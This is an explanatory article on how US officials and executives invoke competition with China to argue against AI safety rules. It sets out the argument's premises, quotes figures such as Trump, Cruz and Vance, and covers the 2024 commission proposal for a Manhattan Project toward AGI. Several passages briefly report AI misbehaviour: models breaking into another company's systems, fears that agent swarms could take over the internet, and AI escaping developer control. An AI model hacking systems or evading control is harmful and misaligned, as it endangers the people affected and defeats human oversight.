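# Competition with China as a reason officials give for setting aside AI catastrophic risk

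## The argument and the terms it uses

The China argument is the claim that the United States should drop, weaken or delay safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) because those rules would let China overtake it. Safety rules are legal duties on AI developers that aim to lower the chance of a catastrophe. Legislators, White House and national-security officials, and technology executives have made the argument. President Trump used it in September 2026 to answer calls for a slowdown from heads of leading AI companies. He said that the United States is ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

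Worry in Washington about Chinese AI goes back to 2017. At first, people cited it mainly to argue for public spending and for keeping advanced chips from China. Its use as an argument against rules meant to prevent a catastrophe is more recent.

### What the terms mean

AI catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. People could misuse a system, for example to help build a biological weapon, or a system could pursue goals its developers did not intend when they can no longer stop it. Much of what politicians call AI regulation deals with other issues, such as privacy, jobs, electricity bills near data centres, and what chatbots tell children. The case for or against those laws is separate, but speakers often don't distinguish them from rules on catastrophic risk, so a statement about China and "regulation" could refer to either.

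Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Researchers have no agreed test for either, so it would be hard to say when anyone had won a race to either. TIME reported that by the end of the Biden administration, some US officials thought whichever superpower reached AGI first would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological superiority large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly. If those officials were right, coming second by a few months could put a country at a permanent disadvantage, though the delay would matter much less if the country could catch up a few months later.

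A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary a year or two later. Safety rules usually apply to frontier models because new dangerous abilities are likely to appear in them first.

A country's lead is how far its best models are ahead of the other country's, which analysts usually measure in months. The delay from a safety rule is how much time it adds to a developer's progress, and it makes sense to measure that in months too, to compare it with the lead.

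### How much the rules demand

Safety rules differ enormously in what they ask of a developer. From the lightest to the heaviest, the main kinds are these:

- Publishing a safety plan. The developer writes down how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them, and makes the document public. This takes staff time, but no model has to wait for it.
- Reporting incidents. The developer tells a public authority when something goes seriously wrong, for example when a thief copies a model or a system gets around its controls. The duty begins after the event and holds up nothing unless the authority then steps in.
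- Outside testing. Independent evaluators examine a model, usually before its release. The delay depends on how long they take and on what the developer may do in the meantime.
- Government approval before release. The developer may not release the model until an authority agrees. Because the authority can refuse, the delay has no upper limit unless the law sets one.
- A pause. Developers stop training models above a certain level of capability, for a fixed time or until they meet some condition. The delay cost is the length of the pause.

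The China argument is much stronger against the heavier duties because they could use up more of the American lead. Suppose American models are six months ahead. Delaying one release by two weeks for testing leaves a lead of five and a half months. If every new model has to wait two weeks, and its developer can't work on the next one during that time, a dozen models use up nearly the whole lead. If the developer can work on the next model during testing, the total loss stays close to two weeks however many models follow. A one-year pause that China ignored would put the United States six months behind, assuming Chinese developers could keep up their pace without new American models to learn from. Publishing a safety plan takes so little time that it could hardly decide a race, though a careless plan might reveal something useful to a rival.

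People who make the China argument do not always draw these distinctions. In 2024 California's legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an opposition website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Abiri (2025), cites a more careful objection. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that a patchwork of state laws could bog developers down and so undermine America's position. This worry about the combined burden of many small duties has some force, since fifty different reporting regimes might well take more time than a single federal test. But it is an objection to the patchwork, and one national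 rule of the same kind would address it.

### The argument in four premises

Few of the people who make the China argument set it out in steps. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. China is racing for the same goal, AGI or superintelligence.
2. Safety rules would slow US developers enough to cost them the lead.
3. A US win is worth the added risk of hurrying.
4. China would not accept the same limits, so restraint cannot be joint.

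Therefore the United States should set the safety rules aside.

In premise 4, joint restraint means that rivals slow down or accept rules together, under terms that each can check. Unilateral restraint means that one country slows down or accepts rules while its rivals do not.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If China is pursuing something else, such as cheaper manufacturing, an American developer does not lose a race to AGI by stopping for a safety test. If the rules cause almost no delay, nobody has to choose between safety and the lead. If the added danger of hurrying outweighs the value of winning, the United States should accept a smaller lead, or even second place. And if China would accept the same limits, both countries could slow down without changing the gap between them. A critic therefore has to defeat only one premise, though a defender can often retreat to a weaker version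 of it. For example, premise 1 does not strictly require Beijing to be aiming for AGI. It may be enough that Chinese companies follow close behind the Americans and would take any opportunity the Americans left them.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University and rejects the argument, divides it slightly differently, into three assumptions: that a burst of speed yields a durable lead, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. The assumption about oversight is premise 2. The other two belong to premise 3, because a win that lasts half a year is worth much less than a lasting one. Abiri takes the race as given, so none of the assumptions corresponds to premise 1. He mentions the refusal of joint limits separately, writing that Washington rejects a global pause on the grounds that authoritarian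 competitors would ignore it.

Abiri also sums up the doctrine as holding that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. That is more than a defender has to say. It is enough that the months a particular rule costs are worth more than the risk that this rule removes, and one can put the comparison as a simple inequality. Let Δw be the amount by which hurrying raises the probability that the United States stays ahead, and V how much better an American lead would be than a Chinese one. Let Δr be the amount by which hurrying raises the probability of a catastrophe, and C how bad the catastrophe would be. Premise 3 holds if

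Δw × V > Δr × C.

If hurrying adds twenty percentage points to the chance of staying ahead and one point to the chance of catastrophe, V has to be more than a twentieth of C for hurrying to be worth the risk. Someone who thinks Chinese technological dominance would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe will easily accept that risk, while someone who has human extinction in mind, and considers it hundreds of times worse than a Chinese lead, will refuse it.

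### Granting that the risk is real

All four premises can be true even if AI could cause a catastrophe. Premise 3 assumes some danger, since otherwise there would be no added risk for the win to outweigh. For example, Abiri recounts that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years, and argued in the same testimony that pausing American development would only hand the technology's power to adversaries. By September 2026 Amodei was asking the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, so believing in the danger evidently does not determine whether someone favors slowing down. House Speaker Mike Johnson also granted a danger when he replied to that appeal. According to AsiaOne, he told reporters that AI needs "some guardrails"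 but that losing the edge over China would be a national security threat.

A defender can go further and argue that the risk is itself a reason to race. If American developers hold back and less careful Chinese developers reach superintelligence first, the catastrophe may happen anyway, starting in China instead of the United States. Δr in the inequality would then be close to zero or even negative. The strength of this reasoning depends on whether Chinese developers are less careful, and on whether they would reach superintelligence without an American frontier to follow.

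The claim that the risk is imaginary is a separate argument that doesn't depend on China. If the dangers are invented, safety rules are a waste of time even if the United States has no rival. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) records Trump making both arguments on 26 September 2026. He likened fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming, then said that people who want brakes want to stop American progress while the country leads China "by a lot". Evidence that AI is dangerous counts against the hoax claim, but a speaker who makes both arguments can still fall back on the one about China, so its premises need to be examined separately.

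### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released a national plan for AI. According to DigiChina's English translation, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), China was to be in step with the advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council spoke openly of international competition and of building a first-mover advantage. It also conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. By 2025, it wanted the country to have the beginnings of AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI security.

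Some people in the American military and in Silicon Valley scoffed at the plan, according to CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Eric Schmidt, who then chaired both Google's parent company, Alphabet, and a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation, took it seriously. At a conference at the same think tank that November, he predicted that the Chinese "will have caught up" by 2020, would be better than the Americans by 2025 and would dominate the AI industries by 2030 (*Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, 2017). His prediction for 2025 was much stronger than the State Council's, which claimed a world-leading level only for some technologies and applications. Schmidt compared the moment to Sputnik, the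 Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 prompted the founding of NASA, and called for a national strategy, more money for basic research and easier immigration for computer scientists. None of this concerned safety rules for AI, which hardly existed at the time.

An early argument against regulation that cited competition with China concerned privacy. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer.

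Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals, which delivered its final report in 2021. Schmidt and the vice chair, Robert Work, wrote in the report's opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They described China as an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and said that the United States must win the competition. They also offered an early version of premise 3, arguing that China's use of AI for surveillance and repression made this a contest of values as well as power, so it mattered who won. The remedies were again mostly money and people: $40 billion for research, which they called a modest down payment, perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip factories, and a new academy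 to train technologists for government. The commission also recommended tighter export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making equipment or AI technology abroad.

The Commerce Department issued those controls on 7 October 2022. They required licences for sending China certain advanced computing chips, items for supercomputers and equipment for its more advanced chip factories, and they restricted the help Americans could give those factories. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, called the policy "a genuine landmark" in US-China relations. The policy built on restrictions that began in Trump's first term, and officials had been preparing it for some time. In August 2022, they privately told the chip designer Nvidia that it would need licences for its A100 and H100 chips. That month, China fired missiles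 around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. A former official told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that the Chinese reaction made steps already "well under way" more urgent, but that the controls were not a direct answer to it.

AGI's role in the decision is harder to establish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses as the official reasons. It quotes an official who cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but it does not mention AGI. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, says that concern about AGI was part of the motive. It credits several people with the groundwork, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at the commission.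 If this account is right, some of the people who pushed to hold China back took catastrophic risk seriously.

In September 2022, a few weeks before the controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Commerce officials repeated the phrase when they explained the new controls to the public, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). Sullivan was talking about hardware and said nothing against safety rules. Applied to AI models, however, the two standards have different consequences. A country that wants to stay a fixed distance ahead can use any extra lead to take precautions,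 whereas one that wants the largest possible lead must count even a small delay as a loss. The Biden administration did not conclude that it should avoid safety rules. It kept the chip controls and also issued an executive order with safeguards for AI developers at home, which Trump revoked on returning to office in January 2025.

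## What officials and executives have said

Most people who use the China argument state one of its premises and leave listeners to supply the others. The one they choose affects what else they have to believe and what evidence could prove them wrong. Their statements take four forms, and many speakers use more than one:

- The comparison: AI may be dangerous, but losing the race to China would be worse.
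- The futility claim: China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does, so American restraint would achieve nothing.
- The values claim: the winner's values will shape the technology, so a free country has to win.
- The denial: the danger is not real, and the race matters.

Only the denial conflicts with taking AI catastrophic risk seriously.

### Losing to China is worse than the risk

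Alex Karp heads Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the American military. In a June 2025 interview with CNBC, he called AI dangerous and then said that "either we win or China will win". He treated the danger as worth accepting to avoid losing to China.

Anyone who argues this way has to be willing to weigh the two sides, so some level of danger would presumably be too high even for Karp, and new evidence about the risk ought to affect his view. He also assumed that one country or the other must win. That leaves out an accident that ruins both and a long contest in which neither gets far enough ahead for the result to matter much.

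Members of Congress have tended to describe the benefits of leading in AI and say little about the risks of hurrying. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that no contest matters more for America's future than beating China in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Banks said the leading nation would "set the terms of the world's economy" and hold the military high ground. The inequality Δw × V > Δr × C expresses premise 3, and Banks gave a reason to think that V, the value of an American lead, is very large. But V is multiplied by Δw, the amount by which hurrying improves the odds of staying ahead. If dropping a particular safety test barely improves those odds, the product can be small even if the lead is very valuable.

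House Speaker Mike Johnson came closer to weighing the two sides. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but feared losing the edge over China. In September 2026 he wanted industry leaders to meet and work out an answer, the Associated Press reported. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reported his warning that rushed regulation could give China an advantage. That objection is to hasty lawmaking, so a carefully drafted safety rule might address it.

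A person can fear both AI catastrophe and China without concluding that there should be fewer rules. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, warned Axios about both in January 2025, days before leaving office. Axios reported that he thought the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. The Biden administration had pursued chip controls and domestic safeguards at the same time.

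### China will build it anyway

In May 2025, Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know. He asked whether China would pause too, and whether Americans would end up at the mercy of Chinese AI if it didn't.

This is premise 4, the claim that joint restraint is impossible, though it leaves open why. Vance was unsure what China would do, but he did not deny that a pause might be wise. A pause that China also observed, and that each side could verify, would resolve his doubt. Anyone who opposes restraint only because it would be futile should therefore welcome serious talks with Beijing. An official who says China will never stop, but has no interest in finding out, must have another reason for opposing restraint.

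Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has made a broader version of the claim. He said at two conferences in September 2025 that "AI is coming whether you like it or not" and that the only question was which nation would win the race. The remark heads the committee's press release *We Must Do Both*. On this view, nobody can prevent the technology from arriving, in China or anywhere else.

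If that is true, it is a good reason to doubt that a pause by the United States alone would prevent superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to skip a safety test, because the test concerns how an American system behaves once it exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American and Chinese developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95², or a little under 10 percent. If safety rules removed the American risk entirely and left the Chinese risk unchanged, the total would fall by about half, to 5 percent.

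A defender can reply that the two risks are connected, because the rules might let less careful Chinese developers reach the most dangerous systems first. But "China will build it anyway" does not show that they would get there first.

### The winner's values will shape the technology

Cruz has relied most on the values claim. In May 2025 he chaired a Commerce Committee hearing titled *Winning the AI Race*, whose witnesses included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Cruz said there that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, and that European-style regulation would get in the way. In September he said, in remarks published by the committee, that the winning nation's values "are going to be reflected in AI", and that in Chinese hands AI would become a tool for surveillance and control across the world.

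In *Will AI's Future be American?*, an opinion article from the same month, Cruz wrote that state surveillance and coercion would eclipse freedom if China wins, while a United States win would lead the world to adopt AI anchored in liberty, human dignity and the rule of law. He cited a Chinese plan to embed AI in 90 percent of the country's economy, including government decision-making.

The values claim has some basis, since a company chooses much of what its models will and won't do, and a government can pressure the company. But the claim holds only if the winner can control what it builds. A superintelligence that had escaped its developers' control would not carry out the wishes of either the Communist Party or the American founders. The people who worry most about catastrophe think nobody yet knows how to give such a system reliable values of any kind. If they are right, Cruz has a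 reason to want American developers to solve that problem before they finish the race, and a rule requiring developers to show they had solved it would serve his purpose.

His two outcomes also depend on which country's AI the rest of the world adopts. That is largely a contest for customers, and a country could win it with cheap, dependable products without being first to build AGI.

Most of the rules Cruz criticized have little to do with catastrophic risk. His SANDBOX Act would let a company that uses or develops AI ask the government to waive or modify a federal regulation for two years, under a written agreement. The company would still have to limit risks to health and consumers and report unexpected incidents. As an example of harmful regulation, Cruz said that rules on electronic medical records had kept researchers from using AI tools that could save lives. He also objected to AI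 laws in Colorado and California and to more than a thousand other state bills, arguing that existing criminal, consumer-protection and liability law already covers AI.

In the title of the committee's release, "we must do both" refers to speeding up AI and managing its risks. The risks Cruz named in the release were fake sexual images, mostly of women and teenage girls, and the effects of social media on children. He pointed to a law he had passed with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that requires platforms to remove such images. His remarks did not address the risk of losing control of AI, though a voter who heard that he favored both acceleration and risk management could easily assume that risk management included it.

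Cruz argued against regulation by comparing America with Europe. He said the two economies were virtually identical in size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, because Washington regulated the internet lightly while Europe required approval in advance. But he named two causes of the gap, technology and the boom in shale oil and gas, so the figure can't show how much of it came from regulation. Catastrophic risk was also never the main issue with the early internet, whose failures people could repair afterwards. Light rules may have been right for it, but that doesn't settle how to regulate a technology whose failures people might not survive.

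### The danger is not real, and the race matters

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity as a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code, with no wants of its own. He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would achieve global dominance in it and the West would not. To prevent this, he wanted American companies to build AI as fast and as hard as they could.

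In Andreessen's view, safety rules would be pointless even without a rival, and competition with China only makes adopting them a worse mistake. Evidence about China therefore could never persuade him to support the rules, but evidence that AI is dangerous could. His position is more vulnerable to such evidence than the other forms of the argument, because someone who denies the danger has to explain away each new incident, while someone who weighs it against the risk of losing to China can accept a good deal of bad news about AI before changing sides.

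In his speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vance came close to denying the danger. He told the assembled governments that the future of AI would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety." He added that this did not mean dropping all safety concerns, and that the moment called for a focus on opportunity. The speech could be read as scorn for the danger or as a judgment about priorities. The second reading better fits his answer three months later, when Douthat asked him about a pause and he cited China as the obstacle without dismissing the danger.

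Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has also been less dismissive of AI risk than his reputation suggests. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 he rejected predictions that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science". But in the same appearance he praised the courage of a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the danger, and said that companies should pause or pace their work if they feel it is out of control. The previous week he had suggested that alarm about AI and hacking was good for the security business. Scribner notes that Nvidia has an enormous stake of its own, because it sells the chips that run the most advanced models.

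### President Trump's refusal of a slowdown

The argument that competition with China justifies setting aside catastrophic AI risk faced its biggest challenge so far in September 2026, when the heads of the companies that were supposed to win the race joined those asking for restraint.

It began on 8 September with the resignation that Huang had praised. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 percent.

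Two days later, as President Trump was leaving Dallas, reporters asked him whether he had any concerns about human extinction. He had none, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was concerned that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win AI. He said the United States was about a year ahead of China and that people considered that a large lead.

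On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to slow down together. One of his reasons was a cyberattack in July, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together build most of the frontier models with which the United States is racing China.

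That Sunday, a reporter at Trump's golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump pointed to the American lead over China and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising things that he said would not happen. He also thought that winning would help deal with the technology's risks, according to the Associated Press.

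On Monday Trump went much further. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) describes a series of posts in which he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He also wrote that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centers, that only China was happy about it, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* adds that he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies and said his administration had already used such tools on Amodei. The same day he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put the call on speaker. Trump told the audience that "the whole thing is a hoax".

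A week later, Trump wrote a message, reproduced in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), saying that the warnings were more of a hoax than climate change and that whoever won AI would win. He said the United States was leading China and that he would not stifle something he considered bigger than the Industrial Revolution. But he also wrote, "We will be careful", and said the Justice Department and other law-enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to".

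Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, attended a lunch at the White House on 29 September. Trump said afterwards that he and the companies had signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. The companies that had asked for a slowdown therefore got outside review, but no law requires it. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and promised that the government would not limit AI's growth. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) also describes him as preferring self-regulation to government rules.

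### Whether his reasons fit together

Trump mainly denied the risk. He also made a claim about the prize, since "whoever wins AI wins" implies that the lead is worth almost everything. In Dallas he came close to making the comparison too, when he set the fear of losing against the fear of extinction, but he had already said he did not fear extinction. If racing adds no risk, any gain from it is enough to justify it. His remark that only China was happy about the campaign hints at the futility claim, because China would benefit from an American slowdown only if it did not slow down too. The values claim played little part in his case, which was about America winning and hardly about what AI would be like if it did.

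A technology can be both decisive and safe. Electricity transformed whole economies without any risk of it escaping human control. But the more decisive Trump says AI is, the harder it becomes to believe that nothing very bad could come of it. If AI can give one superpower a lasting victory over another, it must be able to do things that the loser cannot resist, and a criminal group that got hold of such a system could use it against Americans. To hold that AI is both decisive and safe, Trump must also claim that people will keep it firmly under control however powerful it becomes. Amodei and Coxon disagree with him about that, and calling the danger a hoax is not an argument for either side.

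Trump's own government had treated some AI dangers as real. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their safeguards against hacking. Garekar (2026) recounts in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that officials had to use export-control law because there was no law on AI safety. The same month, Trump signed an executive order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. The ban supports him in one respect, since it shows that he can stop a model. But nothing requires companies to look for dangers before release or to tell the government what they find, and prosecutors mostly act after the harm has occurred.

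The ban held up only one company, and two weeks is about 4 percent of the one-year lead that Trump claimed. He evidently thought a specific threat justified that delay. A president who believes he is a year ahead has time for several such delays, so Trump's claim weakens his case against the lighter safety rules. It weakens his case against an open-ended slowdown less, because that could use up the whole year.

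The most coherent version of his position is narrower than his posts. It is roughly that machines will not take over the world, that people may well misuse AI for hacking and other crimes, but that the government already has the power to stop them, and new laws would add delay without adding much protection. Someone who holds this view can consistently say "we will be careful" and "I will never stifle" in the same week, but he cannot call all the warnings a hoax, because he accepts some of them. He would also have to address the case that existing powers handle worst, a system that does irreversible harm before anyone in government knows what it can do.

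David Sacks, an investor who used to be Trump's AI czar and still advised the White House, told the executives that they needed nobody's permission to slow down. He wrote that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it, he would support their decision to be responsible. Huang had said much the same about companies that feel out of control, and the accord of 29 September rests on the same idea. But a month's delay would help China just as much if OpenAI chose it as if Congress imposed it. If a slowdown would lose the race, Sacks and Huang should have urged the companies to keep going.

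They could answer that a company knows its own models better than a legislature does and can speed up again as soon as the problem is solved, whereas a bad law may last for years. That is a reasonable argument for voluntary action, but it rests on the defects of government and would be just as strong if China had no AI industry. Voluntary action also leaves a company that slows down alone exposed to its American rivals, which is why Amodei said that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough.

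Trump and Sacks disagreed about what the executives stood to gain from regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks suspected the executives of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect them from newer competitors. The same rules could hardly do both. If Trump is right that the rules would ruin these companies, the executives' support for them is some evidence that they mean what they say.

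### The opposite lesson from the same rivalry

Other officials share this fear of China but conclude that the government should do more. At the Senate Banking hearing in June 2026, members of both parties argued that America could lose its edge unless it strengthened safeguards around AI, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the country could not let China or any other adversary gain a technological edge. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said Congress could no longer be "a bystander" while the risks grew nearer and millions more American chips went to China.

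The safeguards they had in mind were mostly export controls. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told Warren that policymakers should be very worried about advanced chips reaching China, where they could strengthen the military and help Chinese companies compete. He urged Congress to pass three bipartisan bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The proposals before the senators would tighten limits on exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Several Republicans objected that restricting American companies too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors.

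That objection has the same structure as the China argument against safety rules, but in this case its opponents were also China hawks. Supporters of export controls accept that the government may reduce American companies' sales to compete with China, so they can't argue that the rivalry always rules out regulating the industry. They can still consistently oppose safety rules, because a chip ban is meant to slow China, while a safety test delays an American developer. Their support for "safeguards" doesn't show that they want tests for catastrophic risk.

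After Amodei's essay, some politicians supported a slowdown. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for decisive action to slow development and protect the American people. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for a full pause on AI that improves itself. Amodei tried to answer the China argument by combining his proposed slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports, so that American companies could slow down and keep their lead.

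Altman's change of emphasis is perhaps the most telling, because at Cruz's hearing in May 2025 he had testified that it would be disastrous to make developers seek government approval before releasing powerful models. Sixteen months later he wrote that slowing down would be well worth it and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as ABC News reported. The two statements are compatible, since a developer can favor a slower pace and still oppose required government approval. But he had stopped treating the race as a reason to hurry, and he now wanted Washington to help with international coordination. Coxon hoped that Chinese researchers studying the same problems would reach the same conclusion and agree to slow down together. Without such an agreement, he said, the United States risked running the same race with China, which "could be equally dangerous".

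## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

In November 2024, nearly two years before President Trump refused a slowdown, a commission that advises Congress urged it to start a government programme to reach AGI first. The commission did not ask Congress to drop any safety rule, so its proposal made only part of the China argument. But it assumed that there was a race to AGI (premise 1) and that winning was worth a national mobilization (much of premise 3). Anyone who accepts both assumptions will find it hard to welcome a rule that slows development.

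### The commission and its influence

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members, who deliver a report every year. The members can hold hearings and receive classified briefings, but they cannot make rules, so their influence depends on whether Congress adopts their proposals. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes the commission as generally hardline on China and inclined to recommend fairly aggressive action.

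Robin Cleveland chaired the commission in 2024, with Reva Price as vice chair. The other members included Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton; Randall Schriver, who had run Asia policy at the Pentagon in Trump's first term; Michael Kuiken, a former adviser to the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer; and Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. Their expertise was mostly in China, trade and defence, and none was an AI researcher.

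All twelve commissioners voted for the report. According to USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), they had heard 59 expert witnesses at six hearings, and they made 32 recommendations. They agreed that ten of these mattered most, and the AGI programme came first. The unanimous vote shows that both parties' appointees supported the idea, but not how strongly each member felt about it, because the vote covered hundreds of pages on subjects ranging from Hong Kong to cheap parcels. Kuiken later said that he had put the idea to his colleagues.

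### What the commission asked for

The commission wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different standards, since a system as good as an ordinary person at everything would meet only the first. The second is close to what most researchers call superintelligence. The difference matters for both safety and planning, because a system that outthinks every human would be much harder to control than one that matches a competent office worker.

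USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report, added two practical measures. One was to give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, so a company takes a risk if it builds a data center or a power plant on the strength of a government promise. A multiyear contract would reduce that risk. The commission named no sum, and Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters story, that it gave no specific investment strategies either.

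The other measure was a "DX rating" for items that AI developers need. The Pentagon uses DX, the higher of two priority ratings, for its most urgent programmes. Suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated and ordinary commercial ones. The rating doesn't increase supply, so if the Pentagon applied it to chips or electrical transformers, for example, a manufacturer might have to make a hospital or a car company wait while it supplied the AGI project.

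The recommendation contained nothing about making AGI safe, such as tests, a plan to keep control of the system, or conditions under which the programme should stop. The commission did ask for safety measures elsewhere in the report. It devoted a chapter to dangerous Chinese consumer goods and wanted federal auditors to check the safety certificates of products imported from China. It also knew that governments were discussing AI risk. In a short passage on diplomacy, it noted that China had attended Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI risk, and that American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024. The commission called this engagement "surface-level" because China had shown little willingness to limit military uses of AI.

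The commission made racing part of the programme's stated purpose, so officials running it would have had to justify every delay against that purpose. In the commission's defence, its job is to advise on competition with China, and it left the details of the programme to the executive branch. The contracts might also have helped with safety, since a government that pays for a system can insist on testing it without passing a new law.

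### The evidence that China was racing

The commission had good evidence that China was a determined competitor in AI. It cited an estimate that state-led investment in Chinese semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014, and another $47.5 billion state-backed fund announced in May 2024. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models. The share of the world's most elite AI researchers working in China rose from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 65 to 57 percent. The Chinese military was buying AI for drones and reconnaissance.

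None of this shows that China was trying to build AGI. The commission said Beijing aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, spread the technology through the economy, and strengthen the armed forces. A government could pursue all three goals with systems far short of AGI.

Much of the commission's evidence also suggested that the United States was ahead. Industry insiders interviewed by the New York Times in February 2024 put Chinese companies at least a year behind in generative AI, and Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said two months later that the gap was at least two years. One think tank estimated that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. The commission thought censorship was holding China back further. Chinese developers had to go through a government security review, prepare between 20,000 and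 70,000 test questions, and submit thousands of others that their models would refuse to answer. But by June 2024, some analysts thought two Chinese models had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures, though GPT-4 was more than a year old by then.

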